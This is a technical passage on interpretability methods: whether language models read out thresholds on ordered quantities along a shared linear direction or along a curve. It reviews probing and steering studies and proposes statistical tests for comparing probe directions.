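About 90 per cent of the way through its layers, Haiku still has to determine whether the next word fits on the line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining, $i$, and each length of the next word, $j$, from 1 to 15. The averages for the two quantities lay in perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately. When the researchers added the vectors for $i$ and $j$, a single flat boundary separated the combinations where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

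This result bears on threshold contrasts more directly than the 150 probes do, although the researchers don't put it that way. Let $v_i$ and $u_j$ be the vectors for the space remaining and the word length, and let $n$ be the vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the cases where the word fits. The word fits when

$$n \cdot (v_i + u_j) > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad n \cdot v_i > c - n \cdot u_j.$$

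For a 4-letter word, this tests whether at least 4 characters remain, and for a 9-letter word, whether at least 9 remain. The vector $n$ is the same in both cases, and only the cut-off changes. A single boundary for all word lengths therefore means one readout direction for up to 15 thresholds on the space remaining, as the shared-direction position predicts.

The evidence is only suggestive. The separation is clean for sums of averages, but on real text the same boundary had an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model can't always predict the next word. Gurnee and colleagues didn't fit a separate boundary for each word length, so we don't know whether separate directions would have done better. The range is also short, and they suggest that this is why a flatter representation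 is good enough here.

Within one model, the evidence favours a curve for counts up to 150 and a shared readout for the last 15 characters. Researchers who reported only one of these layers could have reached either conclusion, depending on the layer.

### Five ordered quantities in smaller models

Bassi and Tomar asked whether the curve in Haiku appears for other quantities. They studied brackets, indentation, tables and numbers in the open-weight models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the number of components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance among each quantity's average activations, along with the scores of their linear probes. Most of the probes were classifiers that pick one value, but the probe for a number's order of magnitude was a regression.

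| Quantity | Values | Components needed | Best test score in each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Column in a table | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Row in a table | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

The table column is the best candidate for a single direction, and the order of magnitude is the worst. Part of the difficulty with magnitude may be that when a model processes a number digit by digit, the order of magnitude can't be determined until the number ends.

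Bracket depth also looks one-dimensional, but the reason doesn't support the shared-direction position. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points in a different one. The component may therefore mostly separate text outside brackets from text inside them, which is a single threshold contrast.

A high share of variance for the first principal component can mean that all the steps are aligned or that one step is much longer than the rest. For example, suppose the ten steps from depth 0 to depth 10 are all perpendicular to one another, and the first is 14 times as long as each of the others. The first component then has more than 90 per cent of the variance, even though no two thresholds share a direction.

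The number of components also depends on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, the first component's share for table rows and indentation jumps to nearly 100 per cent in the middle layers. Bassi and Tomar interpret this as the path collapsing onto one dimension. However, a related summary in their paper shows the first component's share reaching 95 per cent at some layer of the same model even for order of magnitude, the quantity with no clear progression. A few coordinates with very large values could produce such a jump for any quantity, so rescaling the coordinates would be worthwhile before drawing a conclusion.

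They acknowledge that their probes overfit. For bracket depth, the probes were at least 99 per cent correct on the training data but only 53 to 57 per cent correct on new data (guessing would give 9 per cent). They suspect that the probes learned which bracket characters tended to appear at which depth. For order of magnitude, the training $R^2$ was above 0.93 in every model, but the test $R^2$ was negative in the deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B, meaning that the probes there predicted worse than always guessing the average would.

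To test the subspaces, Bassi and Tomar also replaced the part of an activation along the top three components with the same part from a token with a different value, then ran the probe again. For table columns in Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 94 to 11 per cent, the level expected from guessing among nine columns. Swapping the parts along three random directions made almost no difference.

This shows that the information a linear probe uses is concentrated in those directions, which isn't very surprising, since the researchers chose them because they separate the averages. The researchers point out that the test doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on the subspace. The line-breaking experiments in Haiku tested that.

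The study supports different positions for different quantities. Its probes and components both describe values, and none of its measurements compares thresholds. Bassi and Tomar note that their components describe only average activations, that individual activations could scatter around those averages in any pattern, and that the readout directions also depend on this scatter.

### Monotonic directions

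*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Attributes in Language Models*, by Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui (2024), also supports one direction. A representation is monotonic if moving along it corresponds to ever higher values. Monotonicity is a weaker claim than equal spacing and suits threshold contrasts better, because they don't depend on how we space the values.

Bassi and Tomar contrast this finding with their own. None of the top 20 sparse-autoencoder features in any Gemma layer they examined had an average activity that rose or fell steadily with order of magnitude.

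The two findings are compatible. Each of the ten count features in Haiku rises and then falls, but a weighted sum that gives more weight to features for higher counts can keep rising as the count increases, so a direction can be monotonic even if no individual feature is. Bassi and Tomar's regression probes recovered more than half of the variance in order of magnitude on new text, which suggests that at least a rough direction of this kind exists in their models.

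A monotonic direction is only a forward direction for the thresholds. Like the steering vectors in the softmax section, it can exist even when the thresholds have different readout directions, so it is consistent with both a shared readout and a curve.

### Steering along a path

If the steps of S point in different directions, pushing an activation along its curved path should change the output more sensibly than pushing it along a straight line. Bhalla and colleagues tested the first half of this prediction in Llama 3.1 8B. For temperature, they used sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", with 150 different values. They sorted the temperatures into 5 to 10 ranges, averaged the layer 19 activations in each range, and joined consecutive averages with straight segments. This gives a coarse threshold-step path, with one step for each boundary between ranges.

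They then took a sentence near the middle of the scale, added ", which is", and shifted its activation to successive points on the path. The probabilities of seven words, from "freezing" through "chilly" and "warm" to "burning", changed smoothly and as expected. They did the same for age, with words such as "young" and "elderly", and for years, colours and days of the week.

The experiment supports a causal role for the path but doesn't show whether the bends matter, because Bhalla and colleagues describe no comparison with a straight line from the lowest average to the highest. If the path for temperature is only slightly bent, the straight line might have worked equally well. Their table of shapes lists temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines, and years as a helix. But they introduce all these shapes as evidence against single directions, so "line" may just mean that the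 scale has two ends.

Their analysis of years suggests one way thresholds could differ. Most of the sparse autoencoders they trained learned some features for the last digit of the year, which recur every ten years, and others for the decade. If these features reflect the underlying path, the step from 1951 to 1952 should resemble the step from 1961 to 1962 more than the step from 1955 to 1956. The last digit's contribution also returns to its starting point every ten years, so its steps over that period add up to zero. A forward direction for years would then have to rely on the decade and the century.

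Two other studies compare steering along a curved path with steering in a straight line. In the experiment by Sarfati and colleagues described earlier, the curve kept the model's output closer to its target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses an artificial task. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a graph and gave a language model the sequence of words from a random walk on it. Moving the activation between two points along a fitted two-dimensional surface gave separate control over the graph's two coordinates. Moving it in a straight line produced what the paper calls teleportation.

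Such jumps may not prove that the representation is curved. Suppose we steer along a straight line between the final activations for two distant values, with a third value halfway between those values. In each of the two starting contexts, let the halfway value be $p$ times as likely as that context's own value, and the value at the other end $q$ times as likely. At the midpoint of the line, the square-root formula from the softmax section gives the halfway value a relative weight of $\sqrt{p \cdot p} = p$ and each end a relative weight of $\sqrt{1 \cdot q} = \sqrt{q}$.

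The output passes through the halfway value only if $p > \sqrt{q}$. For a bell curve with the two ends $d$ standard deviations apart, $p = e^{-d^2/8}$ and $\sqrt{q} = e^{-d^2/4}$, so the condition holds. But if the model gives the same small probability to every value that isn't close to the current one, then $p = q$, which is less than $\sqrt{q}$, and the output jumps from one end to the other.

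A random walk on a graph may well produce such flat tails, since the next word must be a neighbour of the current one and every other word is about equally wrong. The calculation is exact only at the final layer, so it may not explain the published result. But it shows that straight-line steering can fail because of the shape of the output distributions, even when the readout is a plain softmax. For a quantity such as temperature, where "chilly" is a reasonable second choice after "cold", the tails are less flat and straight-line steering should work better.

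The steering studies measured the probabilities of individual words or numbers, and none reports how the log-odds of exceeding a threshold changed along the path. Their results favour the curve position on step directions, most clearly in the studies that used a straight line as a baseline. They don't show whether "is it warmer than chilly?" and "is it warmer than warm?" have the same readout.

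## How to test whether threshold directions coincide

We can test whether two thresholds have the same readout direction by fitting a probe for each on the same activations and checking whether a single slope vector would predict new data just as well. This is more reliable than measuring the angle between the probes, which can be large even when a single direction would predict just as well, or small even when the thresholds have different directions.

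### Comparing shared and separate slopes

The researcher collects activations from one layer and token position for contexts with known values of S, and labels each context yes or no at every threshold. When splitting the data into training and test sets, the researcher should keep contexts built from the same source text or template in the same set. Probes overfit easily, as Bassi and Tomar's bracket-depth probes did.

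The next step is to reduce the number of dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any $d + 1$ points in general position, whatever their labels. With 4,000 contexts and 4,096-dimensional activations, a probe can therefore fit random labels perfectly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) makes the same point about training data with far more dimensions than examples. When the classes are separable, logistic regression has no finite best slope, because scaling up a slope vector that separates them always improves the fit. A Brant test then has no estimates to compare. For a five-star rating, it would also need the covariance of 12,288 slope differences, whereas reducing the activations to 20 principal components leaves only 60 differences. The components should be computed from separate contexts, and the test is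 worth repeating with different numbers of components, because the threshold directions might differ only in a dimension that the first 20 leave out.

With $p$ components and $K$ values of S, there are three models to fit.

| Model | Slope vectors | Free slopes | With $p = 20$, $K = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes | $w_t = w$ | $p$ | 20 |
| Shared direction | $w_t = c_t w$, with $c_t > 0$ | $p + K - 2$ | 23 |
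| Separate slopes | any $w_t$ | $p(K-1)$ | 80 |

The middle model matters because a Brant test can reject equal slopes when only the lengths differ.

We then compare the models' log loss on new contexts, added up over the thresholds:

$$-\sum_i \sum_t \big[\,y_{it} \log p_{it} + (1 - y_{it}) \log(1 - p_{it})\,\big],$$

where $y_{it}$ is 1 if context $i$ has S above $t$, and $p_{it}$ is the predicted probability. Scoring each question separately avoids a problem that Wurm, Rathouz and Hanlon (2017), in *Regularized Ordinal Regression and the ordinalNet R Package*, describe. Log-odds with separate slopes may stay in order throughout the training sample but cross on new data, and a negative probability has no logarithm. The crossings are still worth counting. In *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, networks with separate weights gave more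 inconsistent answers for faces whose age they got wrong.

*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) predicts the proficiency level of language learners' essays by fitting five kinds of probe, including an ordinal regression and a softmax over levels, to the same activations. However, the softmax probe differs from the ordinal one in the shape of its log-odds as well as in its number of directions, so a difference in accuracy between them wouldn't show whether the threshold directions coincide.

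Wurm and colleagues also offer a compromise between the models, which they call semi-parallel. It writes each slope vector as $w_t = w + v_t$ and penalizes the two parts separately. In the version that suits activations, which doesn't single out individual coordinates, the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\rho \lVert w \rVert^2 + \sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert^2\Big).$$

*The Perceived Impact of Environment on Health in Italy* (2025) explains that if $\rho = 0$, raising $\lambda$ from zero gradually moves the fit from separate slopes to equal ones. The value of $\lambda$ that predicts best on new data indicates how much difference between the slopes the data support.

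However, Wurm and colleagues point out that a penalized model with equal slopes can predict better than one with separate slopes even when the true slopes differ, because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. The comparison should therefore be repeated with increasing amounts of data. If the slopes differ, the model with separate slopes should eventually predict better.

In large samples, by contrast, the Brant test can detect differences too small to matter. Williams suggests that slopes of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80 may not be worth discussing even if they differ significantly. He recommends using information criteria instead, which penalize extra parameters, but cites simulations in which AIC often chose a model that was too large and BIC sometimes chose one that was too small. The held-out loss directly measures how much the extra slopes improve prediction. If many contexts share a template,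 a bootstrap that resamples whole templates gives a more realistic estimate of uncertainty than the usual formula, which treats the contexts as independent.

### Probes can differ when one direction would do

Suppose the activations are exactly a thermometer code. A maximum-margin probe for "S > t" puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest points. Equivalently, it has the shortest $w$ that satisfies

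$$w \cdot x_s + b \ge 1 \ \text{ for } s > t, \qquad w \cdot x_s + b \le -1 \ \text{ for } s \le t.$$

Subtracting the condition for $s = t$ from the one for $s = t + 1$ gives $w \cdot \delta_t \ge 2$. Since $\delta_t$ has length 1, $w$ must have length at least 2, with equality only if $w = 2\delta_t$. Setting $w = 2\delta_t$ and $b = -1$ satisfies all the conditions, because the coordinate at $t$ is 1 for every value above $t$ and 0 for the rest. The maximum-margin probe for $t$ therefore points along the step at $t$, and the probes for different thresholds are at right angles to each other.

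However, the code's forward direction, the sum of all the steps, also classifies every threshold perfectly if the cut-off for "S > t" is at $t - \tfrac12$.

Ordinary probes can have this problem even when they aren't explicitly trained to maximize the margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when the classes are separable, gradient descent on logistic regression without a penalty converges to the maximum-margin direction. Their theorem covers probes without an intercept, but we can treat the intercept as one more weight. This doesn't change the result here, because the lowest value lies at the origin and already forces $b \le -1$.

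Soudry and colleagues also show that the convergence is very slow, so the direction depends on when training stops. It depends on the penalty too. A very strong penalty turns each probe towards the difference between the class means. With the same activations, this raises the cosine similarity between "S > 2" and "S > 3" from 0 to 0.92, the value found earlier for five equally common ratings.

When the data are perfectly separable, the labels don't determine which answer is right, but scatter around each value can. If each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the step probe misclassifies 2.3 per cent of the contexts with S equal to $t$ or $t + 1$, while the sum of the four steps misclassifies 16 per cent. A researcher who sees no errors from either probe should conclude that the data don't distinguish the probes, and collect contexts in which the answers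 are less certain.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report a similar case in a real model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes to distinguish true from false statements of several kinds. These probes were barely better than chance at detecting answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the kinds of data together, however, did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that dissimilar probes and poor transfer don't rule out a general direction. We can look for one by training on everything jointly, as the equal-slopes model does for thresholds. But finding such a direction doesn't show that the model uses it. Steering along the general truth direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along the specific directions improved them.

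Even for a single contrast, the direction depends on the method. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used three standard methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow its system instructions or a conflicting request from the user. At their best layers, the difference of means was 81 per cent accurate, logistic regression 92 per cent, and the difference of means adjusted for covariance 97 per cent. But the directions they found were often very different, with average absolute cosine similarities across layers of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30 for the three pairs of methods. The directions for two thresholds are therefore comparable only if the same method, with the same penalty, produced both.

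### Angles depend on the coordinates

The parabola for five ratings had token vectors $(k, -\tfrac12 k^2)$ and activations $(m, 1)/s^2$. Now measure both the ratings and the centre of the belief from 3 instead of 0:

$$u_k = \big(k - 3,\, -\tfrac12 (k - 3)^2\big), \qquad h = \frac{(m - 3,\, 1)}{s^2}.$$

The score is still $-(k - m)^2/2s^2$ plus a constant that the softmax removes, so every output probability stays the same, but the angle between the first and last adjacent directions changes.

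| | Direction from 1 to 2 | Direction from 4 to 5 | Angle | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from 0 | (1, −1.5) | (1, −4.5) | 21° | 0.93 |
| Measured from 3 | (1, 1.5) | (1, −1.5) | 113° | −0.38 |

Recentring adds the same vector to every token vector, and this shift cancels when we subtract neighbours. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) uses such a shift to give the unembedding vectors an average of zero. Recentring also adds three times each token vector's first coordinate to its second, and this shear changes the angles between directions. But no invertible linear map can make parallel directions diverge or make these four directions parallel, so the four span a plane both before and after recentring.

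*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies which claims still hold under which changes of coordinates. For thresholds, this classification gives the following.

| Claim about threshold directions | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| They are parallel, or they span a given number of dimensions | Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift |
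| They meet at a given angle, or a given share of variance lies in the leading components | Rotations, reflections and uniform scaling |
| A step has a given length | Rotations and reflections only |

Steps and readouts also transform differently. When an invertible linear map $A$ is applied to the activations, a step $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$ but a readout $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting one into the other is consistent with all such maps. The angle between a threshold's readout and its step therefore also depends on the choice of inner product.

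They add that both the claim about a direction and the procedure for finding it must survive the change of coordinates. Penalizing the length of $w$ violates this requirement, and so does maximizing the margin. For example, if we triple each activation's component along the sum of the steps in the thermometer code for five ratings, refit the maximum-margin probes, and translate them back to the original coordinates, they are 18 degrees apart instead of 90. The refitted probes are therefore different readouts, not the old ones redescribed. Logistic regression without a penalty avoids this problem when the classes overlap, because its slopes change to keep its predictions the same. Choosing a subspace by principal components does not avoid it, which is another reason to try several subspaces.

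One might reply that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in those weights are facts about the model we have. Yao and colleagues accept this but say that researchers who want to generalize should show that the angles are stable across training runs. The reply is stronger where a normalization layer divides by the length of the activation, since a shear would change that length. It is weaker inside an attention head, where a change to the queries (the vectors a position uses to look for information) can cancel a change to the keys they are compared with, so that the angles within each set change but the model's output stays the same.

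Ying and colleagues use a cosine that weights each dimension by the variance of the data:

$$\frac{w_t^\top \Sigma\, w_{t'}}{\sqrt{w_t^\top \Sigma\, w_t}\,\sqrt{w_{t'}^\top \Sigma\, w_{t'}}}.$$

The correlation between the two probes' outputs is the same in all linear coordinates. In one set of experiments, it accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

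For thresholds, this measure needs adjusting because the answers to nested questions are themselves correlated. On the thermometer code, the step probes for "S > 2" and "S > 3" are at right angles, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.67 because the answers do. We can remove this effect by letting $\Sigma$ be the covariance among contexts with the same value of S. The correlation is then 1 if the readouts are parallel, and 0 for the step probes if the scatter around each value is equal in all directions.

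### Sampling noise can lower or raise the cosine

Two estimates of the same direction from different samples rarely agree perfectly. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a simple formula for the difference-of-means estimator. Suppose the activations have $d$ dimensions, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each, and the class means are $\rho\sigma$ apart. If we split $n$ examples per class into two halves and estimate the direction in each, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

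$$\frac{1}{1 + 4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

The 4 comes from the noise in each half's estimate, which has variance $4\sigma^2/n$ in every dimension. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it doesn't change the expected inner product of the two estimates, but it lengthens both vectors.

The same calculation, extended here to classes of unequal size, gives the cosine for two separate samples with $n_+$ contexts above the threshold and $n_-$ below it in each:

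$$r_t \approx \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d}{\rho^2}\Big(\dfrac{1}{n_+} + \dfrac{1}{n_-}\Big)}.$$

The smaller class dominates the sum in brackets, so $r_t$ is lower at extreme thresholds. Take $d = 4{,}096$, $\rho = 4$ and 2,000 contexts per sample. For a middle threshold with 1,000 contexts on each side, $r_t$ is 0.66, although a probe along the true direction would be 98 per cent accurate. If only 40 contexts exceed the top threshold, $r_t$ is 0.13. Even if the two thresholds have exactly the same direction, estimates from separate samples would have an expected cosine similarity of only $\sqrt{0.66 \times 0.13} \approx 0.30$.

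*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this square root as a ceiling on agreement when it compares the geometry of different models. We can do the same for thresholds by splitting the contexts into halves $A$ and $B$ and calculating

$$\frac{\cos(\hat w_t^A, \hat w_{t'}^B)}{\sqrt{\cos(\hat w_t^A, \hat w_t^B)\,\cos(\hat w_{t'}^A, \hat w_{t'}^B)}}.$$

A corrected cosine near 1 suggests a shared direction. The paper warns that dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise, so the uncorrected cosine should appear beside the corrected one. Merging the top two ratings is sometimes better than correcting for a ceiling of 0.3, and it doesn't change the readouts at the remaining thresholds.

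Using the same contexts for both thresholds causes the opposite problem. Each context's noise enters both estimates, usually with the same sign, because most contexts are on the same side of both thresholds. For differences of means, the correlation between the two errors equals the correlation between the two answers. So if the activations contained no information about a five-star rating, the estimated directions for "S > 2" and "S > 3" would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.67.

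Steps between average activations have a similar problem, because neighbouring steps share an average that one step adds and the next subtracts. With equal numbers of contexts for each value, noise alone gives neighbouring steps a cosine of −0.5. This could easily hide the slight negative cosine that an exponential kernel predicts, so the two steps should be computed from different halves of the data.

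A bootstrap can also overstate how stable a direction is. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) fits probes to 64 examples in 2,048 dimensions and rightly notes that the direction may be noisy even if the accuracy is good. It resamples the data 200 times and calls a direction stable if the refitted probes have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original. But each resample is drawn from the same data used to fit the original probe. For a difference of means in many dimensions, pure noise would score about 0.71 on this check, and a score of 0.8 would correspond to a cosine of only 0.44 between directions fitted to independent samples. The figures for the paper's own probes may differ, but comparing directions fitted to separate halves of the data avoids the problem.

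Researchers have begun to report such baselines. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) divides patients into halves, estimates the same contrast in each, and uses the similarity between the two estimates as a baseline for comparing different contrasts. Varshney measured split-half cosines of 0.98 to 0.99 for the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. But the class means there were 33 to 61 standard deviations apart, and neighbouring values of a scalar quantity are probably much closer.

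Varshney counts two directions as different only if their cosine is more than two standard deviations below the split-half average. Storing the model's weights with 4-bit precision gave a cosine of 0.965 with the original direction, against a split-half average of 0.980 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the direction had rotated. With 8-bit precision, Varshney detected no rotation, but notes that this doesn't show the direction was preserved. Similarly, two thresholds might have slightly different directions without being counted as different by this test. A split-half baseline also can't detect a bias that both halves share, such as the effect of a penalty.

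### Mixing certain and uncertain contexts

The location-scale example in the plane had log-odds of $(x - \theta_t)e^y$, where $x$ is the centre of the belief and $y$ measures certainty. If $y$ is the same in every context, all the thresholds have equal slopes. If $y$ varies, the result of a linear probe depends on which contexts the researcher collects.

Suppose $x$ is close to 0 in most contexts, and the cutpoints are −2, 0 and 2. The probe for the lowest threshold gives certainty a positive weight and the probe for the highest gives it a negative weight, so the two probes point in different directions.

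Now suppose $x$ is spread evenly over a range much wider than the cutpoints, whatever the value of $y$. For each threshold, $x$ is above the cutpoint in as many contexts as it is below. Certainty makes "yes" more likely above the cutpoint and "no" more likely below it, and the two effects cancel. The best linear probe for every threshold therefore gives certainty a weight of zero, so the probes are parallel. The relation between activations and S is the same as before, but the divergence does not show up in this dataset.

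Similarly, Williams notes that survey data can fail tests of proportional odds when some groups' answers vary more than others'. He adds that modelling this difference in variability explicitly sometimes fits about as well as letting the slopes differ between thresholds.

For a language model with one token per value, the output probabilities give the spread of the belief directly. We can group contexts by spread and compare the slope models within each group. At the final layer, the spread depends only on the activation, so grouping by spread doesn't change the log-odds at any activation, whereas balancing the dataset by S does. Distributions with the same spread can still differ in shape, with one peak or two, so it helps to check the shapes too.

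After testing at fixed certainty, it is useful to vary certainty on purpose, using pairs of contexts that share a median but differ in precision, like the two founding years. If certainty is the only reason the readouts diverge and it varies along one direction, the slope vectors should lie in a plane. We can test this by comparing the model with fully separate slopes to a fourth model, in which the slope vectors span at most two dimensions. The number of dimensions doesn't depend on the coordinates, so this test avoids the problem with angles.

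### What each position predicts

The slope comparison concerns readouts, so the table also uses the steps between average activations, estimated from separate halves of the data.

| Result on new data | Position that predicts it | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes do as well as separate ones, even with plenty of data and varying certainty, and the steps are parallel | Proportional odds on a straight path | Contexts chosen so that the effects of certainty cancel |
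| Equal slopes do as well as separate ones, but the steps bend | A curve with a shared readout, like the zigzag | The same cancellation, or too little data to estimate separate slopes |
| The slopes share a direction but differ in length | A shared direction without proportional odds, as when token vectors lie on a line | A penalty that shrinks the slopes most where few contexts exceed the threshold |
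| Separate slopes do better only when certainty varies, and two dimensions are enough | Separate directions caused by varying certainty | Token vectors on a parabola, which is also a curve |
| Separate slopes do better at fixed certainty, and a few dimensions are enough | Separate evidence for different ranges | Two-peaked beliefs, or one score that is a curved function of the activation |
| Separate slopes do better at fixed certainty, and almost every threshold adds a dimension | A curve with nearly perpendicular steps and even scatter | Many separate kinds of evidence |
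| The probes have low cosines, but equal slopes do just as well | No position in particular | Separable data, sampling noise or the choice of coordinates |
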